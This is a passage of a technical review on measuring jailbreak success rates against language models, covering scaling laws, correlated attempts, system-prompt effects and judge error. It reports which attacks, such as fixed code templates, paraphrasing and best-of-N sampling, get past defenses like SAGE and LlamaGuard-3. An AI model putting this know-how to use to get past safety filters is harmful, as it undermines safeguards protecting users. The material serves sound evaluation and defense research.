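
The exponential factor has little effect at first but dominates as the number of attempts grows. If μ is 0.001, the factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts and 0.00005 at 10,000.

The size of μ depends on the hardest requests. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues forever. But an attack may raise p on every request, including the hardest. For example, if p is at least 0.001 for every request, the unbroken share falls by at least 0.1% with each attempt, which corresponds to a μ of at least about 0.001. Halder and colleagues also derive the change from polynomial to exponential growth in a simplified model from the physics of disordered magnets, where it appears once the attack pulls strongly enough toward unsafe responses.

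On this account, the crossover shows how strong the attack is relative to the target model's safety training. In the paper's data, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B under attack departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for a much stronger OpenAI model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law.

Biroli argues that a crossover can also come from the test set. Any finite list of requests contains a hardest one, and the average must become exponential once that request is the main one left. Removing the ten hardest requests from the 160-request example shows this effect. The number still unbroken is then 94 after 10 attempts, 43 after 100, 16 after 1,000, 3.7 after 10,000 and only 0.0005 after 100,000. The model and the attack are the same as before, so the sharp final drop comes from the test set running out of hard requests.

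To check this, Biroli took random subsets of a 400-request test set. Each subset followed the same curve until its hardest request dominated the result, and larger subsets departed from the curve after more attempts. With all 400 requests, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and Granite as the judge, the departure came at around 100 attempts. With the stricter HarmBench judge, it was estimated from the fitted curve at about 20,000.

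The large gap between the judges suggests that false alarms may be another cause. Biroli read a sample of responses by hand and found that nearly all of Granite's apparent successes on the 20 hardest requests were false alarms. A judge that wrongly reports a success on 1% of responses gives every request an apparent p of at least 0.01, which alone is enough to produce exponential growth. Halder and colleagues also used an automated judge, so false alarms could have contributed to their crossover.

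### The trap model

Biroli goes further and disputes the power law itself. The alternative is a model borrowed from the physics of glass, where particles sit in traps and escape when a random kick carries them over a barrier. Here the trap is refusal, and a jailbreak is an escape. The success probability for one version of a request is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

with a cap at 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, H is an extra barrier that depends on the version of the prompt, and T is the sampling temperature. With A = 2, H = 2 and T = 1, p is 1.8%. A luckier version of the same request, with H = 0.5, has a p of 8.2%.

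A follows a normal distribution across requests. Each new version of a request gets an H from an exponential distribution, and requests differ in how high their H tends to be. Five numbers then describe a target model under a given attack:

- the average of A, which is the model's baseline resistance
- the spread of A across requests
- the average susceptibility to changes in the prompt (the more susceptible a request, the lower its H tends to be)
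- the spread of that susceptibility across requests
- the correlation between a request's A and its susceptibility.

Because the model separates the prompt from the response, it can describe an attacker who writes N versions of a request and samples M responses to each. All M responses to one version fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so for a single request

chance of at least one success = 1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over versions]^N

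Best-of-N sampling is the case M = 1, where only the average p over versions matters and the formula reduces to the usual one for independent attempts. With larger M, the attempts are not all independent, because responses to the same version share the same p. Suppose half of all versions have p = 0.2 and the other half never work. Ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time if each uses a different version, but 45% of the time if they all use the same one.

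In best-of-N experiments on three leading models, Hughes and colleagues found that 500 randomly varied attempts per request got harmful responses to between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as sending each request unchanged 500 times. When they took versions that had worked once and sent each another 100 times, the share of harmful responses ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

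For M = 1, the trap model's main prediction is that ASR@N rises faster than it would under a power law as N grows. Under the model's assumptions, the logarithm of each request's average p has roughly a normal distribution. This distribution has fewer requests extremely close to zero than a Beta does, so fewer very hard requests remain at large N. The local exponent measures how fast the unbroken share is falling at a given N. A value of 0.3 means the share is falling at a rate that would halve it over a tenfold increase in attempts. The local exponent is constant under a power law, but in the trap model it keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N.

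For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. These figures are weak evidence of a drift, because the hardest request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share over most of that upper range. The data for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are more convincing, because no single request accounted for more than half until 5,000 attempts.

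| Attempts | Local exponent, Granite judge | Local exponent, HarmBench judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A beta-binomial curve also steepens at first, but its exponent settles at α once N is much larger than β. In the 12 fits by Feng and colleagues, β never went much above 16, so an exponent that is still rising at 3,000 attempts is hard to reconcile with their model. The rise also matters for forecasts. With the HarmBench judge, if the exponent stayed at 0.24 after 100 attempts, 44% of the requests unbroken at that point would remain unbroken at 3,000, compared with about 22% under the rising exponents in the table.

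The drift would also explain why nine of the 12 anchored forecasts were too low, as were the original power-law forecasts for the models with high success rates. If the exponent rises with N, a forecast that holds it fixed will be too low. Other causes are possible, and Feng and colleagues leave the cause of their own forecasts' errors as an open question.

Biroli fitted the trap model and the beta-binomial model to data from 100 versions of every request, then predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 versions. With the Granite judge, the trap model's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both Qwen models, and the beta-binomial predictions by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. With stricter labels, the trap model was off by less than a factor of 1.1, and the beta-binomial by 1.3 to 1.7. The trap model also did better on requests it hadn't been fitted to. As Biroli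 describes it, the beta-binomial forecast is a plain fit, so it may lack the anchoring step that Feng and colleagues found most accurate.

These factors apply to the share of requests still unbroken, which is often tiny. On the smaller Qwen model with the Granite judge, the two forecasts were equally good up to about 300 attempts. By then fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken, so the choice of forecast hardly affects ASR@N there. On the larger model with the HarmBench judge, 25 of the 400 requests were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and being off by a factor of 1.7 would change the predicted success rate by four or five percentage points.

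Because H is divided by T and A isn't, a model fitted at one temperature also predicts the success rate at every other temperature. Biroli tested this by fitting the model at a temperature of 1 and predicting the results at four other temperatures. Its errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a version in which temperature acted on the whole barrier.

The spread of barriers can also matter more than their average. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had similar average barriers, but Llama's spread was almost three times as large. According to the fits, about half of the requests would remain unbroken on Llama after ten attempts, compared with 59% on Gemma. After 1,000 attempts, about 1.5% would remain unbroken on Llama and practically none on Gemma. A model with a wide spread can therefore look less robust in a small test but more robust in a large one. These figures don't fairly rank the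 two models, though, because Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack for each model so that the typical request had a success rate of a few percent.

All of the evidence for the trap model comes from English requests to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments left the prompt's text unchanged and added random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the model, which an outside attacker can't do. A smaller experiment with random character changes on one model supported the same mathematical form, with different values for the five numbers. Biroli doesn't claim that the trap model covers attacks that refine a prompt step by step, such as GCG and AutoDAN.

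### What would decide between the laws

Running Halder and colleagues' attacks on progressively larger sets of similar requests could settle the disagreement over exponential growth. The crossover should move to larger N as the set grows if it comes from the hardest request in a finite set, but stay where it is if the attack raises p above some minimum on every request. The subset experiment favors the finite-set explanation for random noise, but nobody has shown this for optimized attack text, so both explanations could be correct for the attacks on which they are based.

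Researchers can tell a fixed exponent from a rising one only if they test a wide range of N and many requests are still unbroken at the largest N. HarmBench's 159 requests are too few. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, 4.2% of them, or about seven requests, are unbroken after 10,000 attempts, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A different law that predicted 2.5% would fit almost as well. With 1,600 requests, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points, and researchers could distinguish the two laws.

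Making 10,000 attempts at each of 1,600 requests would take 16 million attempts. In this example, a tester who stopped at the first success on each request would make only about 1.1 million, an average of about 700 per request. A person would have to check each apparent success before the tester stopped trying that request, particularly on the hardest requests, where a few false alarms can distort the whole curve.

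## When does another try count as an independent attempt?

The formula for ASR@k multiplies k chances of failure together, which is correct only if each attempt redraws everything that p averages over, including the wording. An attacker who resends the same wording redraws only the response, and a deterministic model gives the same response every time.

Suppose a model is deterministic, and 5% of the wordings of a request always work while the rest never do. An attacker makes 100 attempts at the request, split equally among some number of different wordings.

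| Different wordings in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 1 | 5% |

On average, five of the 100 attempts succeed in every row, so the per-attempt rate gives no hint of the problem.

Random sampling makes attempts less correlated but not independent, because responses to one wording still share the same p, as in Biroli's trap model. Suppose p varies across wordings by a Beta distribution with α = 0.45 and β = 8.55, which again averages 0.05. Two attempts that share a wording then have a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1), or 0.1. Sending a randomly chosen wording 100 times succeeds at least once 69% of the time, about as often as 23 independent attempts would. For estimating the per-attempt rate, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only about 9 independent ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, k/(1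 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction when estimating the cost of finding a jailbreak, by discounting variants that are nearly the same.

A fixed list of templates eventually runs out. If an attacker has 20 templates, each with an independent 5% chance of working on a deterministic model, the success rate reaches 64% after 20 attempts and stays there. The formula for independent attempts would give 99.4% after 100.

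A filter can also block every variant of a request for one shared reason, such as its topic. Suppose p is 0.05 without the filter, and the filter blocks 80% of attempts. If it blocks them at random, p falls to 0.01 on every request and ASR@100 is 63%. If it blocks every attempt at 80% of requests and none at the rest, the average p is still 0.01, but ASR@100 is only 20%. In the second case, attempts at each request are still independent given its p, which is either 0 or 0.05. Account bans, however, break independence because one detected attempt can stop all later ones.

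### One prompt sent a hundred times

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a best-of-N result is meaningful only if the attempts differ because of randomness in the encoding of the request, the target model or the defense. They learned this from a defect in their own experiments. One of their attacks uses a fixed template to present each request as a code-completion task, so it sent the same prompt 100 times. They had also set the target model's temperature to zero and fixed its random seed, so the 100 responses differed only because of small numerical effects from batching on the server.

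The defect was hard to notice because every stored response really came from the model. The per-attempt rates were still valid, but ASR@100 measured server noise instead of an attacker's search. The researchers checked 95 sets of stored best-of-N results and found the same defect in four rounds of experiments, wherever the template was fixed. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the main experiments.

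They now recommend dividing the median number of different responses per request by N. After the repair, this figure was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. The figure may be low for a harmless reason, such as a filter returning the same standard refusal every time. Even a high figure doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, because a model can word the same refusal in 100 different ways.

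An earlier version of *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had a related defect. Tests of different defenses shared a stream of random numbers, so the attack could replay the same search against two of them. The defenses would then appear to fail on the same requests even if they had no weakness in common.

With the defect repaired, Zhang and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests and compared fixed prompts with varied ones. They tested two defenses. SAGE has the target model assess the request and answer it in a single response, and LlamaGuard-3 is a separate classifier that screens the prompt. The table gives ASR@100 on Llama-3.1-8B.

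| Prompt | No defense | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request, fixed | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Random character changes | 89% | 3% | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 69% | not tested | 52% |
| Code template, fixed | 95% | 67% | 13% |
| Code template, paraphrased request | 99% | 74% | 57% |

The code template raises ASR@100 against SAGE from 7% to 67%, even with the same prompt on every attempt. Paraphrasing the request as well adds too little to distinguish from chance. Paraphrasing matters more against LlamaGuard-3, where doing it inside the template raises ASR@100 from 13% to 57%.

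LlamaGuard-3 let through 13.2% of the attempts that used the fixed code template, but these attempts were not independent. If they had been, with a 13.2% chance each, practically all of the 100 requests would have got through at least once in 100 attempts. Only 14 did, ten of them every time and four some of the time. With random character changes, only 2.6% of attempts got through, but they included attempts at 53 different requests. Most of those 53 still failed because the target model refused them.

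Different prompts aren't necessarily independent attempts. The paraphrases and the character changes each supplied about 100 different prompts per request. LlamaGuard-3 let at least one paraphrase through on 86 requests and at least one character change through on 53. Another classifier, WildGuard, combined with a step that standardized the text, let at least one paraphrase through on 67 requests and at least one character change through on 93. A new version of a prompt gives the attacker a new chance only if it changes something that particular filter responds to.

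The defense can be a source of randomness too. SAGE's verdict is part of the target model's sampled response, so every attempt draws a new verdict. Zhang and colleagues repeated the fixed-template attack at temperatures of 1 and 0, in a separate round with a corrected template. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced ASR@100 from 59% to 16% with SAGE, but only from 96% to 83% with no defense. With SelfDefend, which gets its verdict from a separate model at temperature zero, ASR@100 fell less than with SAGE, from 21% to 13%. The researchers recommend making the screening deterministic and separate from the answer, though they didn't measure how much this would slow responses or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

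On Gemma-2-9B at a temperature of 1, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard-3 stopped 95.6%. SAGE let about a twentieth as many attempts succeed, but those successes were spread over 12 requests, compared with 10 for LlamaGuard-3.

These figures overstate the practical danger. In the main experiments, the fixed code template reached an ASR@100 of 67%, 22% and 15% with SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. When the researchers counted only responses with usable specifics, the figures fell to 24%, 8% and 1%. They also tried to extend the curves past 100 attempts with a beta-binomial model that allowed for unbreakable requests. For Llama, it gave 55% at 100 attempts instead of the measured 67%, so they drew no conclusions about larger budgets. This mismatch may be partly because they fitted the model by matching averages and variances instead of by maximum likelihood.

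### Trying every variant of an attack

Many attacks have settings, such as the template or the number of examples in the prompt, and papers often report the success rate for one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to go with it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure, VSM, shows how far the best variant is from the average one:

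VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if the best one does far better than the average. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds.

One study tested bijection learning, an attack that encodes the request in an altered alphabet taught to the model through examples. It used 36 variants of the attack, one for each combination of six degrees of alteration and six example counts. Each variant got one attempt at each of 100 HarmBench requests.

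| Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81 of the 100 requests, and the 36 variants together succeeded on all 100. A developer who fixed only those 81 failures would have missed 19 requests on which the same family of attacks can succeed.

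VSM depends heavily on which variants the tester includes, and adding useless ones always raises it without changing the danger. The best variant on Mistral-7B left all 26 letters unchanged, so it didn't really encode anything. The six variants with unchanged letters had success rates of 49% to 81%, and on their own they would have a VSM of 0.19 and a UC of 95%. The other 30 variants, most of which rarely worked, raised VSM to 0.80 and succeeded on the last five requests.

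UC is a valid any-success figure for an attacker who runs the whole list, which makes it an ASR@36 here. Comparing it with the best variant's 81% is less fair, because the best variant had only one attempt per request. That comparison mixes the effect of more attempts with the effect of varying the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

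The experiment lacks a control that repeats the best variant 36 times, so nobody can tell how much the other 35 variants contributed. If each attempt with the best variant had an independent 81% chance of success on every request, two attempts would break 96% of the requests. If it failed on the same 19 requests every time, repeating it would still break only 81%.

Maple and colleagues also tested PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a request based on the target model's response. They describe its three templates as complementary because different templates broke different requests. With one round on Mistral-7B, the templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and together they broke 48%. If their successes overlapped only by chance, the expected combined rate would be 49%, so this result isn't evidence that each template suits particular requests. Three attempts with the best template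 could break up to 56%, so they might have done as well.

PAIR's later rounds depend on earlier ones by design. Timm and colleagues call such attacks dynamic and leave them out of their test, which covers only static attacks that don't adapt to the target's responses. This dependence can help the attacker. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of the three templates rose from 20% with one round to 59% with three. Three independent attempts at the one-round rates could have reached at most 49%, and less if some requests were harder than others. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since there were only 100 requests. On Qwen3-0.6B, the three-round average was about equal to the corresponding maximum, 67%.

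### A system prompt shared by every attempt

Tests that use new wordings and random sampling usually still keep the system prompt fixed. The system prompt is the standing instruction, often written by the company running an application, that the model reads before the user's message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) define an operational state as the condition that earlier context, including instructions and conversation history, puts a model in. They varied only the system prompt, comparing the default with five prompts that each described a personality trait.

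One experiment used 50 AdvBench requests. The attack prompts were prepared in the default state, then sent unchanged to the target model in all six states at temperature zero. Without an attack, every model refused every request in every state. The LAA attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% in the default state to 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The AutoDAN attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% in the default state to 2% with an agreeable personality.

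At least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than the default in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack. That count is weak evidence by itself. If the default and the five personalities were interchangeable, the default would have the highest rate about one time in six, so at least one personality would beat it in about 17 or 18 of the 21. The size of the largest shifts is much more convincing. Ordinary role prompts shared online also had large effects. Across 15 of them, LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B ranged from 10% to 86%.

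On Llama-2-7B, the success rate on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests was 1.5% in the default state and 54% with the conscientious personality, but this jump didn't carry over to two other test sets, where the rate was 0% in all six states. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the default success rate from 2% to 20% and narrowed the differences between states, but for AutoDAN the differences grew.

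Attempts that share a system prompt are linked even across different requests, so adding requests doesn't make them independent. For LAA on Llama-2-7B, the standard error of a 2% success rate on 50 requests is about two percentage points, while the standard deviation across the six states was 20 points. Park and colleagues summarize this spread with a State Sensitivity Indicator, which is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rates, written as fractions. Under LAA, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar default success rates of 88% and 90%, but their indicators were 0.88 and 0.62. The lowest rate in any state was 72% for Llama-3-8B and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B.

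Whether to take a union over states depends on the attacker's access. An attacker using a model through its API can often write the system prompt and try several versions, while one using a company's customer service bot has to accept the company's system prompt.

### What to report about the attempts

A report that gives ASR@k should state what changed between attempts and what stayed fixed, including the wording, the sampling settings and seeds, the defense and the system prompt. Besides the number of attempts, it should give the number of different prompts and responses per request, and state whether the prompts came from a random generator, a fixed list or a process that reacts to earlier responses. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a comparison in which two attacks each had up to five candidate responses per request. One attack asked for five answers to the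 same prompt, while the other searched through successive rewordings, so the candidates weren't equally independent.

Testers should also resend one unchanged prompt k times as a control. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B without a defense, random character changes succeeded on 89 of 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each, but resending the unchanged request succeeded on 52. Without the control, a reader would attribute all 89 successes to the character changes.

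## How much of a measured jailbreak rate is judge error?

Each time a request is resent, the target model has another chance to comply and the judge has another chance to make a mistake. The judge can flag a failed attempt as a success (a false alarm) or overlook a real success (a miss). Suppose a target model never complies, and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability f, independently of the others. The measured ASR@k is then 1 − (1 − f)^k, although the true value is zero.

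| False-alarm rate, f | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 98% | practically 100% |

Published judges often have false positive rates above 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best of the six wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attempts as successful in one set and 3.9% in the other. Both sets contain borderline responses, and the second leaves out refusals, so the rate on plain refusals is probably lower.

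*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows how much the measured rate depends on the judge after many attempts. The researchers sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each. The share of requests counted as broken was 100% with keyword matching (checking for refusal phrases), 80% with a fine-tuned classifier, 50% with the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% by manual inspection. The manual figure is informal, because the reader had no written criteria. If it is roughly right, about 29 of the 50 requests that keyword matching counted as broken were false alarms. Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

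With one attempt per request, the same keyword check had found no successes on these 50 requests. A small test can easily miss a false-alarm problem. A judge with an f of 3% has a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 safe responses. But if it sees 100 safe responses to each request, it will flag 95% of the requests at least once.

False alarms can also change which attack looks best. One attack in the same study translates requests into languages with little training data. Of eight attacks, it ranked first by keyword matching, with a measured jailbreak rate of 96%, and last by the Qwen3 judge, with 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one target model's responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

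Misses lower the measured rate, but they usually distort ASR@k less. A judge that catches a random half of the successes has roughly the same effect as halving the number of attempts. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, that would lower ASR@100 from 74% to about 66%. Misses matter more when they are systematic. If a judge never labels fake news as harmful, a request for fake news will count as unbroken however many attempts succeed.

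### Correcting a per-attempt rate

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its specificity is the share of failures that it passes, which is 1 − f. If a fraction a of all attempts really succeed, the judge flags a fraction

r = s·a + f·(1 − a)

and solving for a gives the corrected rate:

a = (r − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

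In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the GCG attack. The first author labelled every response by hand and found 48 successes. LlamaGuard-3, one of the judges, missed 3 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 20 of the 992 failures, so its true-positive rate s is 93.8% and its false-positive rate f is 2.0%. In a similar test, the corrected rate would be 8.7% if it flagged 10% of the responses and −1.1% if it flagged 1%. A negative result can happen by chance when few attempts succeed, or because f is lower on the new responses.

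The correction assumes that s and f are the same on the new test's responses as on the labelled ones. This assumption fails for the HarmBench classifier, another of the eight judges. Across both target models, it caught 27 of the 48 successes and raised 6 false alarms, so its combined s is 56% and its combined f is 0.6%. The last row of the table shows the result of applying these combined figures to each model.

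| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier, uncorrected | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench classifier, corrected | 6.9% | 2.4% |

The correction nearly doubles the gap between the models, although under the human labels their rates differ little and Llama-3's is slightly higher. The classifier detected 17 of 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3. Of the 16 it missed on Llama-3, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to measure the judge's errors on each model separately.

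Some of these misses are disagreements about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues' labelling rules count steps toward making a weapon as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but count fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. One person applied the rules, and someone else using different rules would have found different errors in the same judge.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested the HarmBench classifier and three small language models on 596 responses from the classifier's own validation set. Three people had labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the 45% figure.

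| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The same responses would give a jailbreak success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on which judge scored them. The three language-model judges are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger or better-instructed judges may miss far fewer successful jailbreaks. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with written criteria missed 9 of 48.

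The HarmBench classifier has a recall of 97% and a false-alarm rate of about 16% here, compared with 56% and 0.6% in Wan and colleagues' test. The false-alarm rate was probably lower in their test because most of the responses were easy to recognize as refusals. A tester can't assume that a judge's error rates from an earlier paper will hold for a new attack.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-3B, it lowers the rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, because precision doesn't account for harmful responses the judge misses. Precision also depends on how common successful jailbreaks are. If only 1% of responses were harmful and the HarmBench classifier had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, about 6% of the responses it flagged would be harmful.

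### What a blind audit found

To check for false alarms, Biroli hand-labelled 500 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's four million responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. After setting aside 37 unclear cases and weighting the rest to represent all four million, Biroli estimated that 14% of the responses flagged by the Granite judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier and 88% for responses flagged by both. But HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge had flagged, while Granite caught 85%.

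Biroli also found that 3 of 96 responses that both judges had passed were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million responses in all, so at that rate they missed about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as the two judges caught between them. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 340,000.

On these estimates, 3.7% of all responses were harmful, and Granite flagged 4.4%. Granite's per-attempt rate may have been nearly right even though six in seven of its flags were wrong, because its false alarms and misses roughly canceled out.

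Judge errors don't cancel out in ASR@k, where one false alarm is enough to count a request as broken. On the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 responses that Granite had flagged and HarmBench had passed. Only 2 of those flags were right. Granite flagged about 1.4% of the responses to these requests, and at that rate each request has a 76% chance of counting as broken within 100 attempts.

### Why ASR@k is harder to correct

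Suppose a judge never misses a success. An attempt then avoids a flag only if it fails and the judge doesn't raise a false alarm, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − f). If f is the same for every request and false alarms are independent, the true rate follows from the measured one:

1 − true ASR@k = (1 − measured ASR@k) / (1 − f)^k

Small errors in the judge's false-positive rate, f, cause large errors in a corrected ASR@100 because false positives compound over 100 attempts. If the measured ASR@100 is 63%, the true value is about zero when f is 1%, but 40% when f is 0.5%. Suppose a tester runs the judge on 1,000 responses known to be safe and gets 10 false positives. The 95% interval for f is 0.54% to 1.83%, so the true ASR@100 could be anywhere from zero to 37%. The same uncertainty would shift a corrected per-attempt rate by only about one percentage point.

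The formula also fails if f varies between requests. An average f of 1% could mean that the judge always flags safe responses to one request in 100 and never flags safe responses to the others. False alarms would then add at most one percentage point to ASR@100, instead of up to 63. When Biroli added a single false-alarm rate to the trap model, the best fit for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was about 0.3%. That is well below the rate of roughly 1.4% on the hardest requests, so a single rate can't describe this judge.

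*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) corrects the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. For the paper, human annotators labeled 6,642 responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged, from five attacks on four open models, and found only 22% of them harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the correction but the lowest after it.

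This correction is reasonable if testing of each request stops at the first flag. If testing continues, the correction lowers the rate too much, because a request with several flags is more likely to have at least one real success. At 22% precision, five independent flags would include a real success 71% of the time, so Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flags for each request. But flags on the same request often share a cause, so the actual chance may be lower. Precision also varies by request. At the 2% precision that Biroli found on the hardest requests, even five independent flags would include a real success only about 10% of the time, so a tester can't treat a given number of flags as proof.

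The paper's title refers to its finding that four other judges did little better than chance on these responses. The responses were unusually hard to judge because StrongREJECT had already flagged all of them, and half of the balanced sample used to compare the judges were its false alarms. The judges would score much higher on a full set of responses that included ordinary refusals.

### Asking the judge ten times

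*The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), proposes a stricter rule to filter out lucky successes. Under their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), a jailbreak prompt counts as successful only if all k verdicts on it are harmful. With verdicts r_1 to r_k, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe,

CAS = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k

and the reported success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1.

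The rule can apply at two stages. During the search for a jailbreak, a candidate prompt has to pass k times before the attack accepts it. At the later evaluation, a finished prompt has to pass k times to count. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks (best-of-N sampling, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark and two sizes of LlamaGuard-3 as judges. They ran each attack with five random seeds and varied k and the temperatures of the target model and the judge at both stages.

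With the judge at a temperature of 0.5, raising k, the number of passing verdicts required, from 1 to 10 at the evaluation stage lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Requiring ten passes instead of one during the search raised the later ten-verdict success rate by 12 to 30 points, because fewer borderline prompts reached the evaluation. The size of the experiment is unclear, since the paper mentions a 10-prompt evaluation set in one place and 1,000 prompts in another.

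Inconsistent judging seems to explain the drop that Monteuuis and colleagues present as evidence that jailbreak prompts don't work consistently on their target models. In their control, with the judge at temperature zero, the success rate was exactly the same at k = 10 as at k = 1 in every combination. If the judge had scored a new response each time, the rate should still have fallen, because some prompts would have worked on one attempt and failed on another. The flat curves suggest that the judge scored the same response ten times. They also conflict with the paper's appendix, which models CAS as the every-time rate, p^k, because that rate would stay constant only if every p were 0 or 1.

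CAS at the evaluation stage therefore measures how consistent the judge is, not how consistently the jailbreak works. The lower figure may not be more accurate, either. A judge that recognizes a harmful response 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so requiring ten unanimous verdicts discards real successes along with false alarms. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the 12 to 24 point drop came from removing false alarms. A majority vote would be safer, since the same judge would flag the response in at least six of ten verdicts 99.8% of the time.

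For a judge that gives its verdict in a single token, setting the temperature to zero has almost the same effect as taking a majority vote over unlimited verdicts, because the judge always outputs its more likely verdict. Crescendo's success rate at k = 10 was 32% with the judge at temperature 1 and 86% with it at temperature zero. CAS results are therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't give the judge's temperature.

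To measure the target model's consistency, a tester has to send the prompt again and judge each new response. The paper describes a search stage that sends every candidate to the target model k times, so the rule at that stage would test the target model and the judge together.

### What reduces judge error

Fixing the judge's model version, instructions, temperature and cutoff makes results repeatable. Changing the cutoff alone can change the measured rate a lot. One of Wan and colleagues' judges scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Fixed settings don't make the judge accurate, though. At temperature zero, it will repeat the same mistake every time it scores the same response, and false alarms will still accumulate over different responses.

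For any-success metrics, a low false-alarm rate is usually worth some extra misses. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) chose Llama-3-70B as the judge for *JailbreakBench* partly for this reason, accepting that it might understate every attack's success rate. Combining judges helps less reliably. When both judges in Biroli's audit flagged a response, they were right 88% of the time, but both flagged only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one had caught. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong.

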